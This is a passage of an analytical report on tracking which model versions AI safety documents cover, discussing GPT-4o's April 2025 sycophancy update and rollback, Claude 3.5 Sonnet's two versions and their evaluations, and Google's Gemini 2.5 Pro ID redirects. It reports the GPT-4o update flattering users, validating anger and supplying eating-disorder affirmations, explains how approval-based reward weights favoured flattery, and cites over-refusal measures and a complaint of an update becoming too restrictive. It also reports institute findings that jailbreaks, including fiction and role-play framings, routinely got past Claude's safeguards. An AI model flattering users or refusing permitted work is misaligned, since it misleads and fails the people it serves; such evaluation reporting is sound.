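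OpenAI introduces these results as coming from "GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini, and o1". Given the card's date, "GPT-4o" could plausibly mean the November snapshot, but the May and August snapshots and the model in ChatGPT were also available. OpenAI used "GPT-4o" as a baseline again in its system card for GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. By then it had updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT once more, so the name could also refer to that version. A baseline score helps readers judge the new model whichever version OpenAI tested, but it counts as a safety result for the November snapshot only if they know that OpenAI tested that snapshot.

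OpenAI did write a supplement for GPT-4o, but for a different purpose. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), dated 25 March, accompanied the release of image generation in ChatGPT. The new feature could produce photorealistic pictures, transform images that users uploaded and put legible text into pictures. The addendum covers only the "marginal risks" of these abilities, meaning the risks they added to those GPT-4o already had. OpenAI built on safeguards and experience from DALL·E, its earlier image generator, and Sora, its video generator.

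The addendum's timing shows that it had little to do with routine updates. Two days after it was published, on 27 March, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new GPT-4o checkpoint that followed instructions more closely and wrote better code. OpenAI's release notes for that checkpoint describe its improvements in several paragraphs but don't mention safety tests.

OpenAI also has a second, shorter card in one of its code repositories. The *GPT-4o model card* refers readers to the main card for the full evaluation and explicitly excludes images and custom fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples. OpenAI had opened fine-tuning of the August snapshot to all developers on 20 August 2024, so this card does not apply to the checkpoints customers could make from that snapshot.

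In May 2025, OpenAI created its first regular place for updated safety scores, the *Safety evaluations hub* (2025). OpenAI explains there that system cards describe a model's safety "at launch", and that it planned to publish results on the hub on an ongoing basis. Any score there for the November snapshot would have appeared almost six months after users began using it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a candidate update has to pass safety evaluations before release, but that the company writes public system cards only for "big new launches". If this process, described in May 2025, was much the same in November 2024, OpenAI tested the snapshot but did not publish the results.

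### The update of April 2025

OpenAI gave that explanation only because an update went wrong. On 25 April 2025, it announced a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The changes described in the release notes seemed routine: the model would choose better moments to save memories about a user, solve scientific and technical problems more reliably, and guide conversations more proactively.

The new version turned out to be sycophantic, seeking users' approval at the expense of honest or sensible answers. OpenAI later acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them.

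#### How the training went wrong

OpenAI builds each major update by repeating post-training. It first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI tests many small changes to this process separately, then combines them in one model.

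The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. These included a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs-up ratings probably increased sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. Saved memories also increased it in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that they did so generally.

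A small example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on user approval. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and approval has 0.1, the flattering answer's advantage is

0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.13,

so training favours the frank answer. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the advantage becomes

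0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.5 = +0.01,

and training now favours flattery. Neither signal has changed, and the main one still has more than twice the weight of the other. OpenAI has not published its actual signals or weights.

#### Which tests OpenAI ran

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Experienced staff talked to the model at length. They weren't looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about the model's changed tone, but a few reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

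The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on malicious users, such as people asking for help to harm others. OpenAI also checked answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but mainly to track progress over time. It had no release test for sycophancy. OpenAI does red teaming and tests for severe risks, such as cyberattacks, only for models that might be at the frontier or products with new risks. It does not say whether it did either for the April update, and it gives no scores for the tests it did run.

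The person at risk from a sycophantic answer is often the user who asked for it, so a malicious user is the wrong model for this failure. OpenAI's August 2024 system card raised a related concern. It described early testers who used language suggesting a bond with GPT-4o, such as "This is our last day together", and said that OpenAI would study emotional reliance further. Nine months later, by OpenAI's own account, this research had still not become part of its pre-release checks, so no later version had to pass a test for emotional reliance.

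#### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed GPT-4o's system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that week therefore talked to the earlier checkpoint, then the April checkpoint, then the April checkpoint with different instructions, and then the earlier checkpoint again, all under the name GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't identify the version it restored, but it was presumably the one from 27 March, the last update in the release notes before April's.

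#### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, change its training and system instructions, and let more people test models before release. It also wanted to offer a choice of default personalities, because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and no single default could suit them all.

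OpenAI made firmer commitments about testing in its longer account of 2 May. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try the model first.

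OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce future changes to the models in ChatGPT "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain the known limitations of each update. It did not promise to publish safety scores for each update or to say which checkpoint the scores came from, so users still could not check that a new version was as safe as the old one.

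The evaluations hub appeared within two weeks. It initially covered harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), hallucinations and conflicting instructions, but not sycophancy. In OpenAI's release notes, the June 2025 entry for an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice mode lists known limitations, including occasional sounds resembling advertisements or background music. A March 2026 entry for an update to GPT-5.3 Instant, a later ChatGPT model, describes only improvements, in a single sentence.

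### Withdrawal, and the card's final form

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, two weeks after announcing the date. It did not change the API then, and in July its developer page still listed GPT-4o snapshots. In August OpenAI announced that several speech-transcription models with "gpt-4o" in their names would shut down in February 2027, but these are separate products from the text snapshots.

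OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o does not list the versions released under that name. In August 2026, six months after GPT-4o had left ChatGPT, the card's web page still carried its original date of 8 August 2024. By contrast, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Luna, a small model from September 2026. The addendum's title gives the date of the update it covers, 29 October 2026.

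## Which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did each safety document test?

Anthropic released two models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and wrote a separate addendum for each, so it is usually clear which model a result belongs to. METR and two government bodies that test AI models, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (US AISI and UK AISI), also published reports and mostly labelled the version they tested. It is harder to tell whether the testers had exactly the checkpoint that customers later received.

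| Date | Document | Name used | Version covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 June 2024 | Anthropic's first addendum | "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" | June; UK AISI had a "near-final" checkpoint |
| 22 October 2024 | Anthropic's second addendum | "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" | October |
| 30 October 2024 | METR's report | "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original)" | June |
| 19 November 2024 | US AISI and UK AISI's joint report | "Sonnet 3.5 (new)", with a model ID | October, in a "pre-deployment version" |
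| 31 January 2025 | METR's update | "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" | Probably October |

### The June addendum

Anthropic wrote an addendum rather than a new model card because it regarded the model as an evolution of the Claude 3 family. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* refers to the model only as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" and gives no model ID. The name was unambiguous in June because only one version existed. Anthropic identified two competitors' models more exactly, citing one from OpenAI as `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` and a Llama model from Meta by its checkpoint date, 15 April 2024.

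UK AISI tested a "near-final model" before the release and shared its results with US AISI. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had given UK AISI "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so only the addendum shows that the tested checkpoint might differ from the released one. Anthropic doesn't explain what changed between the two or include UK AISI's results. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, reported that UK AISI would publish some of the results later. METR also did an "initial exploration" of how well the model could work on its own, but Anthropic doesn't identify which checkpoint METR used.

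Anthropic's staff tested for dangerous abilities in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and autonomous work. For each area, they set a score in advance that would indicate the model might be close to ASL-3, the level at which Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stricter safeguards. If the model had exceeded one of these scores, a council of staff and outside experts would have decided whether it needed more tests or more protection.

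To keep refusals from hiding what the models could do, OpenAI used a research-only GPT-4o and Anthropic used what it calls "internal research techniques". Anthropic warned that its results might still underestimate a model trained only to be helpful. The new Sonnet was more capable in risky areas than Claude 3 Opus, previously Anthropic's strongest model, but stayed below the preset scores. Anthropic classified the new model as ASL-2, meaning that the company saw no risk of catastrophic harm. It published no figures for these tests and did not say whether they used the final checkpoint.

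### What the October upgrade changed

The second addendum, Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, covers Claude 3.5 Haiku and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its tables label the two Sonnet versions "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". It again omits their model IDs, although a footnote cites an OpenAI model as `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`. Readers can still match the new label to `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022` by release date, because Anthropic released only one Sonnet that day.

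The unlabelled "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in the October addendum is clearly the June model. Its scores match those in the June addendum to the decimal on every test that appears in both, so Anthropic presumably copied them. The October addendum also gives the June model's scores on tests that Anthropic had not used before, including SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | Subject | June model | October model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
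| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| Anthropic's coding test | Fixing bugs and adding features | 64% | 78% |
| TAU-bench, retail | Customer service with software tools | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| TAU-bench, airline | The same, with harder cases | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 59.4% | 65.0% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 71.1% | 78.3% |
| MMLU (five examples, with reasoning) | General knowledge | 90.4% | 90.5% |
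| DocVQA | Questions about documents | 95.2% | 94.2% |

The gains were largest on tasks that take many steps. General knowledge hardly changed. The score on the document-reading benchmark fell slightly, but human raters preferred the October model's work with documents 61% of the time. They were almost evenly split on coding (52%) and following instructions (51%).

The upgraded October model could also operate a computer by looking at screenshots and issuing clicks and keystrokes, an ability the June addendum does not mention. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, it completed 14.9% of tasks when limited to 15 steps and 22% when allowed 50. People complete about 72%. Developers got this ability in a public test version, at the same price and under the same product name as before, according to Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*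 (2024).

### Refusals and harm

The October model also refused less. Anthropic measured refusals with toxic and harmless messages from WildChat, and with XSTest, a set of harmless prompts designed to expose excessive caution.

| Measure | June model | October model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct refusals of toxic WildChat prompts | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Wrong refusals of harmless WildChat prompts | 11.0% | 5.3% |
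| Wrong refusals on XSTest | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The October model failed to refuse 10.8% of toxic prompts, three times the June model's 3.6%. Its refusal rate of 89.2% was also lower than those of the three Claude 3 models, which ranged from 90.0% to 93.6%. Yet Anthropic's red team, which covered fourteen policy areas in six languages, found that overall harm rates were "similar to, but slightly improved over" those of the June model.

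Both findings can be true, because a refusal rate is not a harm rate. In the main Claude 3 card, Anthropic explains that it detects refusals by having another model grade the answers and by searching them for matching text. Neither method is meant to measure how much damage an answer could do. For any set of prompts,

harm rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of the remaining answers that are harmful.

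The October model answered three times as many of the toxic WildChat prompts, so the harm rate on them would have stayed level only if the harmful share of the answers had fallen to a third of what it was. That could have happened if most of the additional answers were to messages that were rude but safe to answer, such as a homework question full of insults. Anthropic doesn't describe the answers, so this is only a possibility.

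The prompts also differed. The WildChat messages came from ordinary users, while the red team concentrated on areas such as election integrity, child safety, cyberattacks and violent extremism. A model can become more permissive about crude language while remaining strict about extremism. The red team did find that both new models struggled with nuanced requests and requests framed as fiction, role-play or art.

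A third result falls between the other two. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and compared the two Sonnets' replies. The October model gave the less harmful reply 48% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Anthropic gives no margin of error, but this is hardly evidence of a large change in either direction.

The WildChat scores mostly suggest a model with a higher threshold for refusing, and only slightly worse at telling toxic prompts from harmless ones. Signal detection theory offers a rough way to separate the two effects. Suppose the model gives each prompt a danger score and refuses above some cut-off, and that the scores of harmless and toxic prompts form two bell curves of equal width. The refusal rates then determine how far the cut-off lies from the centre of each curve, and the sum of these distances is the gap between the curves. In standard deviations, the gap is

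June: 1.80 + 1.23 ≈ 3.0

October: 1.24 + 1.62 ≈ 2.9

The model's ability to tell the prompts apart, measured by this gap, barely changed. Its cut-off for refusing rose from 1.23 to 1.62 standard deviations above the average harmless prompt, so it refused less readily.

XSTest doesn't fit this account, because a higher cut-off should have reduced wrong refusals there too. But it has only about two hundred prompts, and the rise from 1.7% to 4.3% amounts to roughly five of them. If the two models' answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

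√(0.017 × 0.983 / 200 + 0.043 × 0.957 / 200) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 points, against an observed difference of 2.6. Chance could easily explain it.

The most likely reading is that Anthropic made the model more likely to answer without making it much more harmful. But the evidence on harm comes mainly from the red team, and Anthropic compared the red team's harm rates only in words, without publishing the figures. A developer whose users send messages like those in WildChat would have had good reason to repeat the tests before moving to the October model.

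### The framework tests in October

Anthropic states that its October models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The June model had not triggered it either, because its increase in effective training compute was too small. In both cases Anthropic tested for dangerous abilities anyway, saying that regular practice would improve its methods.

Before releasing the October Sonnet, Anthropic ran:

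- automated tests of knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a study of how much the model helped non-experts, and manual red teaming;
- hacking challenges that covered finding and exploiting weaknesses in programs, websites, networks and encryption;
- software engineering tasks, as an early sign of the ability to act autonomously.

The October model did better than its predecessor in all three areas, but Anthropic judged that it did not need ASL-3 safeguards in any of them. As in June, Anthropic published no scores. It also said it had improved its methods for drawing out the model's abilities, so some of the gain may come from better testing.

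In a separate assessment of computer use, red teamers identified possible abuses such as creating accounts in bulk, spreading content at scale and getting past age checks, but considered none of them imminent. Anthropic then decided that the ability did not call for new framework tests. Clicking through a graphical interface does not supply missing knowledge of biology, for instance, and hackers who need help using one probably lack the other skills for an extreme attack.

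This part of the assessment is based on reasoning rather than testing, but a specialist outside the company held a similar view. In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk dated two days after the release, Barnes (2024) called the ability to use a desktop "maybe surprisingly unimportant" for METR's evaluations. She argued that a sufficiently capable model should be able to do almost everything by typing commands.

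In the October addendum, Anthropic no longer mentions a "near-final" checkpoint. It says that US AISI and UK AISI tested "the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet model" before deployment and that METR conducted an independent assessment. The institutes' own report describes more carefully what they tested.

### METR's report on the June model

METR published its report on the June model on 30 October, eight days after the upgrade. The June model was no longer the newest Sonnet, though developers could still request it by its dated ID. By then, most readers would probably have taken "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" with no further label to mean the newer version. METR's *Evaluation reports* index page avoids this confusion by listing the report as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original)".

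METR was already working on the newer model. In her talk, Barnes showed preliminary results for both versions and asked Anthropic to fix its naming schemes because they had made her graphs confusing to label.

The difference between the two Claude 3.5 Sonnet checkpoints depended heavily on how METR divided their computing time. METR gave them AI research tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, and compared them with human experts who had spent about 44 working days on the tasks in total. The two checkpoints did not differ much when each had one continuous attempt with eight hours of computing time. When METR split the eight hours into half-hour attempts and kept the best result, both improved, but the October model improved more.

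Barnes was unsure which method was fairer. Picking the best of many attempts works when a task has a clear score and a failed attempt does no harm. In a real organisation, a failed attempt can break things, and nobody may notice which attempt was best. So a safety document could truthfully describe the upgrade as either a small or a substantial advance in AI research, depending on the test.

### The joint institute report

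The document that US AISI and UK AISI published on 19 November identifies the models tested more precisely than any of the others. It gives the new Sonnet's model ID as `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022` and the old one's as `claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620`. It also lists the dated IDs of two OpenAI models used for comparison. According to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), this was the first time the institutes had shared results from parallel tests of a model before its release.

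Even here, the model ID does not establish which weights the institutes tested. They write that they assessed "a pre-deployment version" of the new model and that an updated version might produce different findings. The ID names the snapshot that Anthropic later sold, and the report does not show that the two were identical. The report also gives two release dates, 22 October in the introduction and 10 October in the methods section. The date in the model ID supports 22 October.

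The old Sonnet had been on sale for months, so its dated ID is enough to identify it. The same is true of `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, the August snapshot of GPT-4o. OpenAI's system card does not mention it, but this report about a Claude model includes dated test results on the snapshot's hacking ability.

The main comparisons between the two Sonnets are:

| Test | Institute | June model | October model |
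| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level (29 tasks) | UK | 82% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (14 tasks) | UK | 29% | 36% |
| Cybench, public hacking challenges (40 tasks) | US | 25.3% | 26.5% |
| Improving machine-learning programs (9 tasks) | US | 46% | 57% |
| Software engineering | UK | 64% | 66% |
| Machine learning | UK | 0% | 5% |
| General reasoning | UK | 29% | 47% |

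In the UK hacking scores, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The Cybench scores are averages over all attempts. For the machine-learning programs, 0% means no better than a simple starting solution and 100% means as good as the best human result.

Many of these differences are smaller than they look. At apprentice level, the October model solved five tasks and the June model four. On the nine machine-learning tasks, the standard errors were 7.3 and 5.3 points, which gives the difference a standard error of about

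√(7.3² + 5.3²) ≈ 9 points

if the two results are independent. The October model's lead was 11 points, and US AISI did not consider it statistically significant. (The report's summary says that the best comparison model scored 48% on this test, but in the detailed table the June Sonnet has the highest score of the comparison models, 46%.) The October model was ahead by a wide margin at classifying images but far behind at making a language model run faster, where it scored 10% to the June model's 47%.

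The October model improved most clearly in general reasoning, where it did better on all six groups of tasks. The biggest rise was in working out whether activities would be profitable, from 30% to 87%. The two models' software engineering totals were nearly identical, but the October model was much better at repairing small code libraries (95% against 60%) and worse at the easier of two sets of server repairs (76% against 86%). UK AISI warns that missing attempts and mislabelled failures may have affected some of these scores.

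In hacking, the October model outperformed the June model mainly at exploiting known types of weakness at non-expert level, where it solved 82% of 17 tasks and the June model solved 59%. Neither model solved any of the three hardest tasks. When experts gave the October model hints on tasks it had failed, it often found a weakness or made a sensible plan but still could not carry out the attack.

US AISI also tested practical biology with multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods, DNA sequences, and figures and tables from research papers. The October model performed about as well as the comparison models, and below human experts in most categories. When it had software tools for analysing DNA sequences, it did slightly better than the experts on the sequence questions. UK AISI tested biology too but did not publish its findings.

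The comparison between the two Sonnets is fairer than the comparison with OpenAI's models because the institutes had tuned their agents to work well with both versions of Claude. However, they had limited time with the new model and expected users to find ways to get better performance from it.

The findings on safeguards were less favourable. US AISI and UK AISI's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that jailbreaks could routinely get past the safeguards the institutes tested, as earlier research had found with other companies' models. According to the detailed report, a method UK AISI had developed against the June model also worked on the October model without changes. The October model resisted some methods better than the June model did, and others less well.

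These results apply to the safeguards in the version the institutes received. The institutes did not test Anthropic's other measures, monitoring how people use its models and blocking requests or accounts. The institutes caution that their findings alone are not enough to determine whether the model was safe to release.

### METR's update of January 2025

METR lists its next report on the subject, dated 31 January 2025, as "Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1". The title no longer includes "(original)" or "(new)". The Sonnet is most likely the October model, since METR had already reported on the original and had been testing the upgrade since the previous autumn.

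Two weeks later, METR again distinguished between the versions. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) compared DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with both "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old)" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)". On METR's general tests of autonomy, DeepSeek-V3 was about as capable as the old Sonnet and less capable than the new one. Without the labels, these two results would have seemed to contradict each other.

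## What happened when Google redirected a Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoint, and which version did its model card cover?

When Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it gave the new model its own dated ID, and requests to the old ID still reached the old model. But when Google released a new Gemini 2.5 Pro checkpoint on 6 May 2025, it began redirecting requests for an older one, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, to the new one. It updated the model card the same day. The revised card distinguishes the two versions more clearly than OpenAI's GPT-4o card does, but Google had tested only the March version for three of the four kinds of dangerous ability the card covers.

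### The redirect of 6 May

Google offered the March checkpoint under two model IDs. `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, released on 25 March, was experimental and free. `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, a paid preview, followed on 4 April. The two IDs almost certainly led to the same weights. Google later treated them as one version in its model card, and a developer who compared the two found their answers identical, according to *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum.

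The May checkpoint had its own ID, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google product manager Kilpatrick (2025) said developers were getting it a couple of weeks ahead of schedule and that the previous iteration "now points to the most recent version (05-06)". He wrote that developers didn't need to do anything to get the improved model and that the price stayed the same. Google also announced the redirect in its API release notes that day.

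A program that requested the March preview now got its answers from the May checkpoint, with no error and no change to its own code. One developer who posted in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* had sent a prompt of about 102,000 tokens to the March ID and received an answer that broke off too early to be usable. The response metadata named the May version. The developer had spent hours looking for a bug, because a wrong model name normally produces an error, and had assumed nobody else had the problem.

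### One ID, two checkpoints

The redirect affected one ID on one of Google's two developer services, the Gemini API and the enterprise-focused Vertex AI.

*What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) records that on the evening of 7 May, a developer found that the free experimental ID still returned the March version, though it had briefly seemed to return the new one just after the release. Another user replied that Google had redirected only the paid preview. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* reports that on Vertex AI, even the paid preview still led to the March checkpoint, which developers established by comparing answers from the different dated IDs there.

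For a time, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` referred to the May checkpoint on the Gemini API and the March checkpoint on Vertex AI. Anthropic had ruled out such a split for its own snapshots. A researcher who published a result for Google's March preview in mid-May would have had to name the service as well as the model ID.

Kilpatrick then announced a "temporary pause" in free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. The pause closed the experimental ID, which was the last way to reach the March checkpoint through the Gemini API. A developer in the thread suspected that the pause was connected to a rush of people using the experimental ID after word spread that it still led to the old model. Such a rush may have added to the demand, but the developer had no usage figures, and a popular free model can run short of capacity without one.

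Users who wanted the March version back could move to Vertex AI, where the experimental ID had a low request limit but the preview ID worked. A copy of Google's Vertex AI page from 6 June still lists the experimental version.

### Was the change silent?

Developers complained that Google had switched the model without warning, and that a model ID containing a date ought to keep leading to the same model. Some people who liked the new version also made the second complaint. Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, praised a picture it had drawn but was "not a fan" of a clearly dated ID suddenly leading to a new model. He had rushed out an update to his software to support the new ID, and only later learned from the end of Google's post that the update was unnecessary.

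Google's earlier naming gave developers some reason to expect a fixed version. In September 2024, Google released `gemini-1.5-pro-002` and pointed a separate alias, `gemini-1.5-pro-latest`, at it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such pair of names in May 2025, so a dated preview behaved like an alias.

Google has a fair case. It announced the redirect publicly, kept the price the same, and had labelled the product a preview. On Vertex AI it offered previews "as is". In another forum thread, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, one user argued that the May preview was meant for feedback and testing and was never intended for production. A critic of the redirect conceded in the same thread that the preview policy might allow Google to remove a model without warning, but objected that Google had instead sent requests to a model developers had had no chance to test.

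I would call the change announced but badly signalled.

Google announced the redirect in posts that day but gave no advance notice. Redirected programs kept running, and their owners received no automatic alert. The preview label is a better reason for withdrawing a checkpoint than for replacing one. Returning an error would have alerted developers but also stopped many applications. The redirect was probably better for someone running a casual chatbot, but a developer who had spent weeks testing prompts on the March version would have preferred the error.

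Techzine reported one complaint about what the model would discuss. A developer named Darcy wanted Google to restore "consent-based settings" that had let apps like his work with sensitive content. Google confirmed that it knew of the report but had not explained the problem, which could have come from the new weights or a separate filter. An update can make a model too restrictive for a legitimate use, and a falling rate of safety violations would not reveal that.

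Google replied on the forum eight days later, according to the updated title of *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. It thanked the developers and said it would take their views on dated models and versioning into account, but it did not commit to keeping dated IDs fixed. In June, a developer in the thread who liked the newest version noted that Google still hadn't clarified what its model names meant or whether anyone could rely on them.

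### Better at web apps, worse at long stories

The May checkpoint was a large improvement at the task Google had concentrated on. In Google's *Build rich, interactive web apps with an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the company reported a gain of 147 Elo points on WebDev Arena, where people compare web apps built by different models. Under the usual Elo formula, a lead of that size means an expected win rate of

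1 / (1 + 10^(−147/400)) ≈ 0.70,

so people would prefer the new version's app about seven times in ten.

Google's model card from May compares the two checkpoints on eleven benchmarks. The new version did better on two, both about code, and slightly worse on the other nine. The table shows most of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | March version | May version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | Writing code | 70.4% | 75.6% |
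| Aider Polyglot (whole files) | Editing code | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| Vibe-Eval | Understanding images | 69.4% | 65.6% |
| MRCR, 128,000 tokens | Finding details in long texts | 94.5% | 93.0% |

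Google described performance as similar in most areas and significantly better in code, which is reasonable because most of the losses are only a point or two.

Developers reported a much bigger loss with long texts. One had used the March version to compare legal documents and found that the results were now "broken". Another company's internal tests began to fail. To support such reports, a developer pointed to Fiction.liveBench, a benchmark of 36 questions about 30 stories, with each story in several lengths. According to Epoch AI, a model has to track the order of events, work out what the characters know and infer what the author only implies.

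The published scores do show a drop. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* gives 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at around the time of o3's release in April, when the March version was the only one available. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025)*, which takes its figure from the benchmark's own leaderboard, gives 67% for the May version. If each score came from 36 questions and the results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

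√(0.906 × 0.094 / 36 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 36) ≈ 0.092,

or about nine points. The drop is 24 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the real loss could be a good deal smaller or larger.

The comparison is imperfect because The Decoder's article concerns texts of 128,000 tokens, while Epoch AI lists one score without a text length. Also, 90.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 36. It would fit 29 out of 32, so the set of questions may have changed, or some answers may have been missing.

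According to the developer who raised the matter, the leaderboard showed nearly identical scores for the March and May previews after the redirect, while the experimental March ID kept its much higher score. This is what we would expect if the March preview's new score came from the May checkpoint. A benchmark entry under a dated name could therefore be for a model from a different date.

Scores on MRCR, Google's own long-context test, fell by only 1.5 points at 128,000 tokens and 0.2 points at a million. Both results could be right, because the two benchmarks measure different things. A model may still find a particular passage in a long text but follow the plot less well.

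### June: a third checkpoint and a second redirect

Google released `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05` on 5 June. Willison (2025), in *gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05*, warned readers not to mix up the month and day and confuse it with `05-06`. Google reported gains of 24 Elo points on LMArena, a general comparison site, and 35 on WebDev Arena. These gains were much smaller than the one in May and correspond to expected win rates of about 53% and 55%.

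Google also said it had responded to feedback by improving the style and structure of the model's answers. Kilpatrick wrote that the new version "closes [the] gap on 03-25 regressions", as quoted in *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*. So a month after presenting the May version as an improvement that required no action, Google acknowledged that the May version had been worse than the March version in some respects.

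Long-context recall seems to have recovered. The Decoder later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro led Fiction.liveBench and held up better than o3 on the longest texts. Google's own figures can't confirm the recovery, because the company had changed its test. Google DeepMind's page for the model lists the June version at 58.0% on MRCR v2 at 128,000 tokens, while the earlier card lists the May version at 93.0% on a different test.

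Users were divided again. One developer's early tests suggested that the June checkpoint was better than the March one. Another, who worked with academic and legal texts, found that its summaries left out facts that could create legal liability. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025), a developer asked Google to keep the May version longer because their agent worked well with it but ran too slowly on the June one.

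On 17 June Google released the stable model, `gemini-2.5-pro`. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) stated in *Gemini 2.5* that it had "no changes from the 06-05 preview". On that basis, readers can apply test results for the June preview to the stable model, at least as far as the weights go.

In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan*, a developer reported an email from Google that gave 19 June as the May version's last day. The developer was still using the March ID and wondered why Google was retiring the newer version first. Another user explained that the March ID had been redirecting to the May version for weeks.

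Google redirected both previews to the stable model on 26 June and shut down the experimental March ID. This time its release notes had announced the May preview's redirect in advance, but some people missed it. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the May version's answers had become less detailed and less accurate, and asked whether Google had silently replaced it. The reply confirmed the redirect and referred the customer to the changelog.

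The two preview IDs therefore had the following history on the Gemini API. The last row assumes that Google shut them down on 2 December 2025, as it had announced.

| Period in 2025 | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 April to 6 May | March checkpoint | Not yet released |
| 6 May to 26 June | May checkpoint | May checkpoint |
| 26 June to 2 December | June checkpoint | June checkpoint |

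The March ID led to the March checkpoint for 32 of its 242 days, or about 13% of the time.

Google continued to redirect previews after that. On 26 February 2026 it announced that it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` on 9 March, when it redirected the ID to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`. Developers had eleven days' notice, and the ID contained no date, but "shut down" again meant that the old model became unavailable while its ID kept working.

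### The first model card, three weeks late

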